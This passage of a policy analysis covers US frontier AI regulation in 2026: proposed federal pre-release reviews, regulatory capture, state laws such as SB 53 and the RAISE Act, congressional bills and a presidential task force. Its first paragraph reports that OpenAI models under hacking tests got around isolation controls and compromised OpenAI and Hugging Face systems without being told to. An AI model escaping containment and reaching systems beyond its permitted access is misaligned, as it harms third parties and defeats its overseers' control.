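OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a different kind of failure. During hacking tests, the company's own models, running with reduced safeguards, got around the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Employee vetting would not have prevented this, because the models under test carried out the intrusion.

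Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly have introduced a bill that would direct the NSA to find weaknesses in advanced AI systems and issue guidance against theft, sabotage and espionage, according to ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Seeks Enhanced Protection for Sensitive AI Systems*. Guidance is a modest step because labs could still treat security as a business decision.

### Delay and capture

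Opponents of a fixed regime worry first that it would reduce innovation. In May, when the White House was considering reviews before release, the James Madison Institute said they could be more intrusive than the Biden-era reporting rule that Trump had attacked as "radical". The libertarian Cato Institute is more open to legislation. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Londono (2026) agrees that a federal law could help companies and consumers, but only if it replaces the states' separate laws, which he considers costly and confusing.

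Rasser answers the worry about delay with three points: the 30-day review would run largely alongside tests that labs already do, companies could plan for it, and a respected American certificate might help them sell abroad. These points apply better to OpenAI or Anthropic than to a small developer, which may do little testing of its own and so would be delayed for most of the 30 days. A month also matters when rivals can catch up quickly. Moonshot needed about seven months to match Mythos Preview at hacking, so a 30-day delay would have taken about a seventh of that lead.

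The other worry is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. Rasser argues that the June order was already an example, because a company's private report to a cabinet secretary led to the shutdown of another company's product. To protect the agency, he would stagger its leaders' terms, use several competing evaluators, fund it publicly and make Congress renew the law periodically. He considers the risk "strictly less" than under the current system. That seems too confident, because a captured agency could keep new competitors out for years, while a private report to a cabinet secretary may hurt a rival for a few weeks.

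The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation would rely less on private evaluators. Under its August blueprint (ARI, 2026), the government would set binding standards and enforce them with its own examiners. Accredited private verifiers would help only once there was a market for them that could resist capture.

### What the developers ask for

Some developers now want compulsory rules. In December, Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) called for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, alongside companies' own tests and independent assessments. Microsoft also wants "an important, evidence-based conversation" about putting the most dangerous abilities off limits. In October, OpenAI asked governments for common transparency rules and stronger public institutions to test models before release. It wants governments to adopt agreed safeguards now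 and tighten them as they learn more.

Michael's suspicion of such appeals has some basis, since a large company can pay for compliance more easily than a small one. But Microsoft's testing requirement would apply only to models at the "true frontier", so most small developers would be exempt. A more realistic concern is who writes the standards. Microsoft wants governments to build on industry practice but keep authority over the requirements. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, objected to letting AI companies set the rules and asked for mandatory independent audits.

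### What state law already requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and requires them to report serious incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law starts in 2027 and will require annual independent audits from 2028, as Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

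These state laws are modest by design. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the most demanding state bills failed, while those that mirrored industry practice passed. Even so, Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects how California applies SB 53 to affect AI governance elsewhere.

State laws don't settle the security questions because they mostly require companies to disclose information. A state can't grant an export licence, run the NSA's classified test or tell Commerce to withdraw an order. California's law was already in force on 12 June and gave Anthropic no protection. Its 15-day reporting deadline would also have been too slow to help. Even if Amazon's jailbreak had counted as a reportable incident, which is doubtful, a report counted from 11 June would not have been due until 26 June, the day Lutnick began to ease the order.

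### The bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June. It would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois and override state laws on developing AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could still regulate how people use the models. A commentary from LawAI, which studies AI law, called the draft a true compromise that all sides dislike.

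In July the same two members proposed *The FRONTIER Act* (2026). Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The largest developers would have to hire licensed independent verifiers to assess their safeguards. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an essay on LessWrong, notes that companies would have 72 hours to report critical incidents and that three of the four reporting triggers require no actual harm. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) would check every year whether the verifiers remained independent of the industry.

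Other proposals range from record-keeping to prohibition:

- **Incident tracking.** Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* would improve how the government tracks AI security and safety incidents.
- **A power to block models.** Senate negotiators drafted a bill in September that would let Washington block unsafe models, impose a duty of care on developers and override state AI laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes it).
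- **Federal testing.** Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published principles in October that include a federal testing role, as reported in Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).
- **A ban.** Bernie Sanders wants to prohibit superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level AI department, according to Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

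None of these proposals was close to becoming law in the autumn. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) described a reported bill by senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar as a long way from a deal. After the midterm elections, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) pointed out that any bill would also have to survive a veto from a president who favours light regulation.

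### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, after his preferred name for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with Michael, the Federal Trade Commission's chairman Andrew Ferguson and the government's personnel chief Scott Kupor. The task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). It has 120 days to write a report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026).

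The 120 days began when the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, so they end on 12 February 2027. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that members also agreed to commission a study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of the models. According to the White House, members did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting.

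The most immediate change is a system for labs to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force's leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". Michael, who cites the June order as proof that export controls work, will build the system and manage the government's relationship with the labs. A developer that fears a similar order if it reports a jailbreak has a reason to wait until it has a fix.
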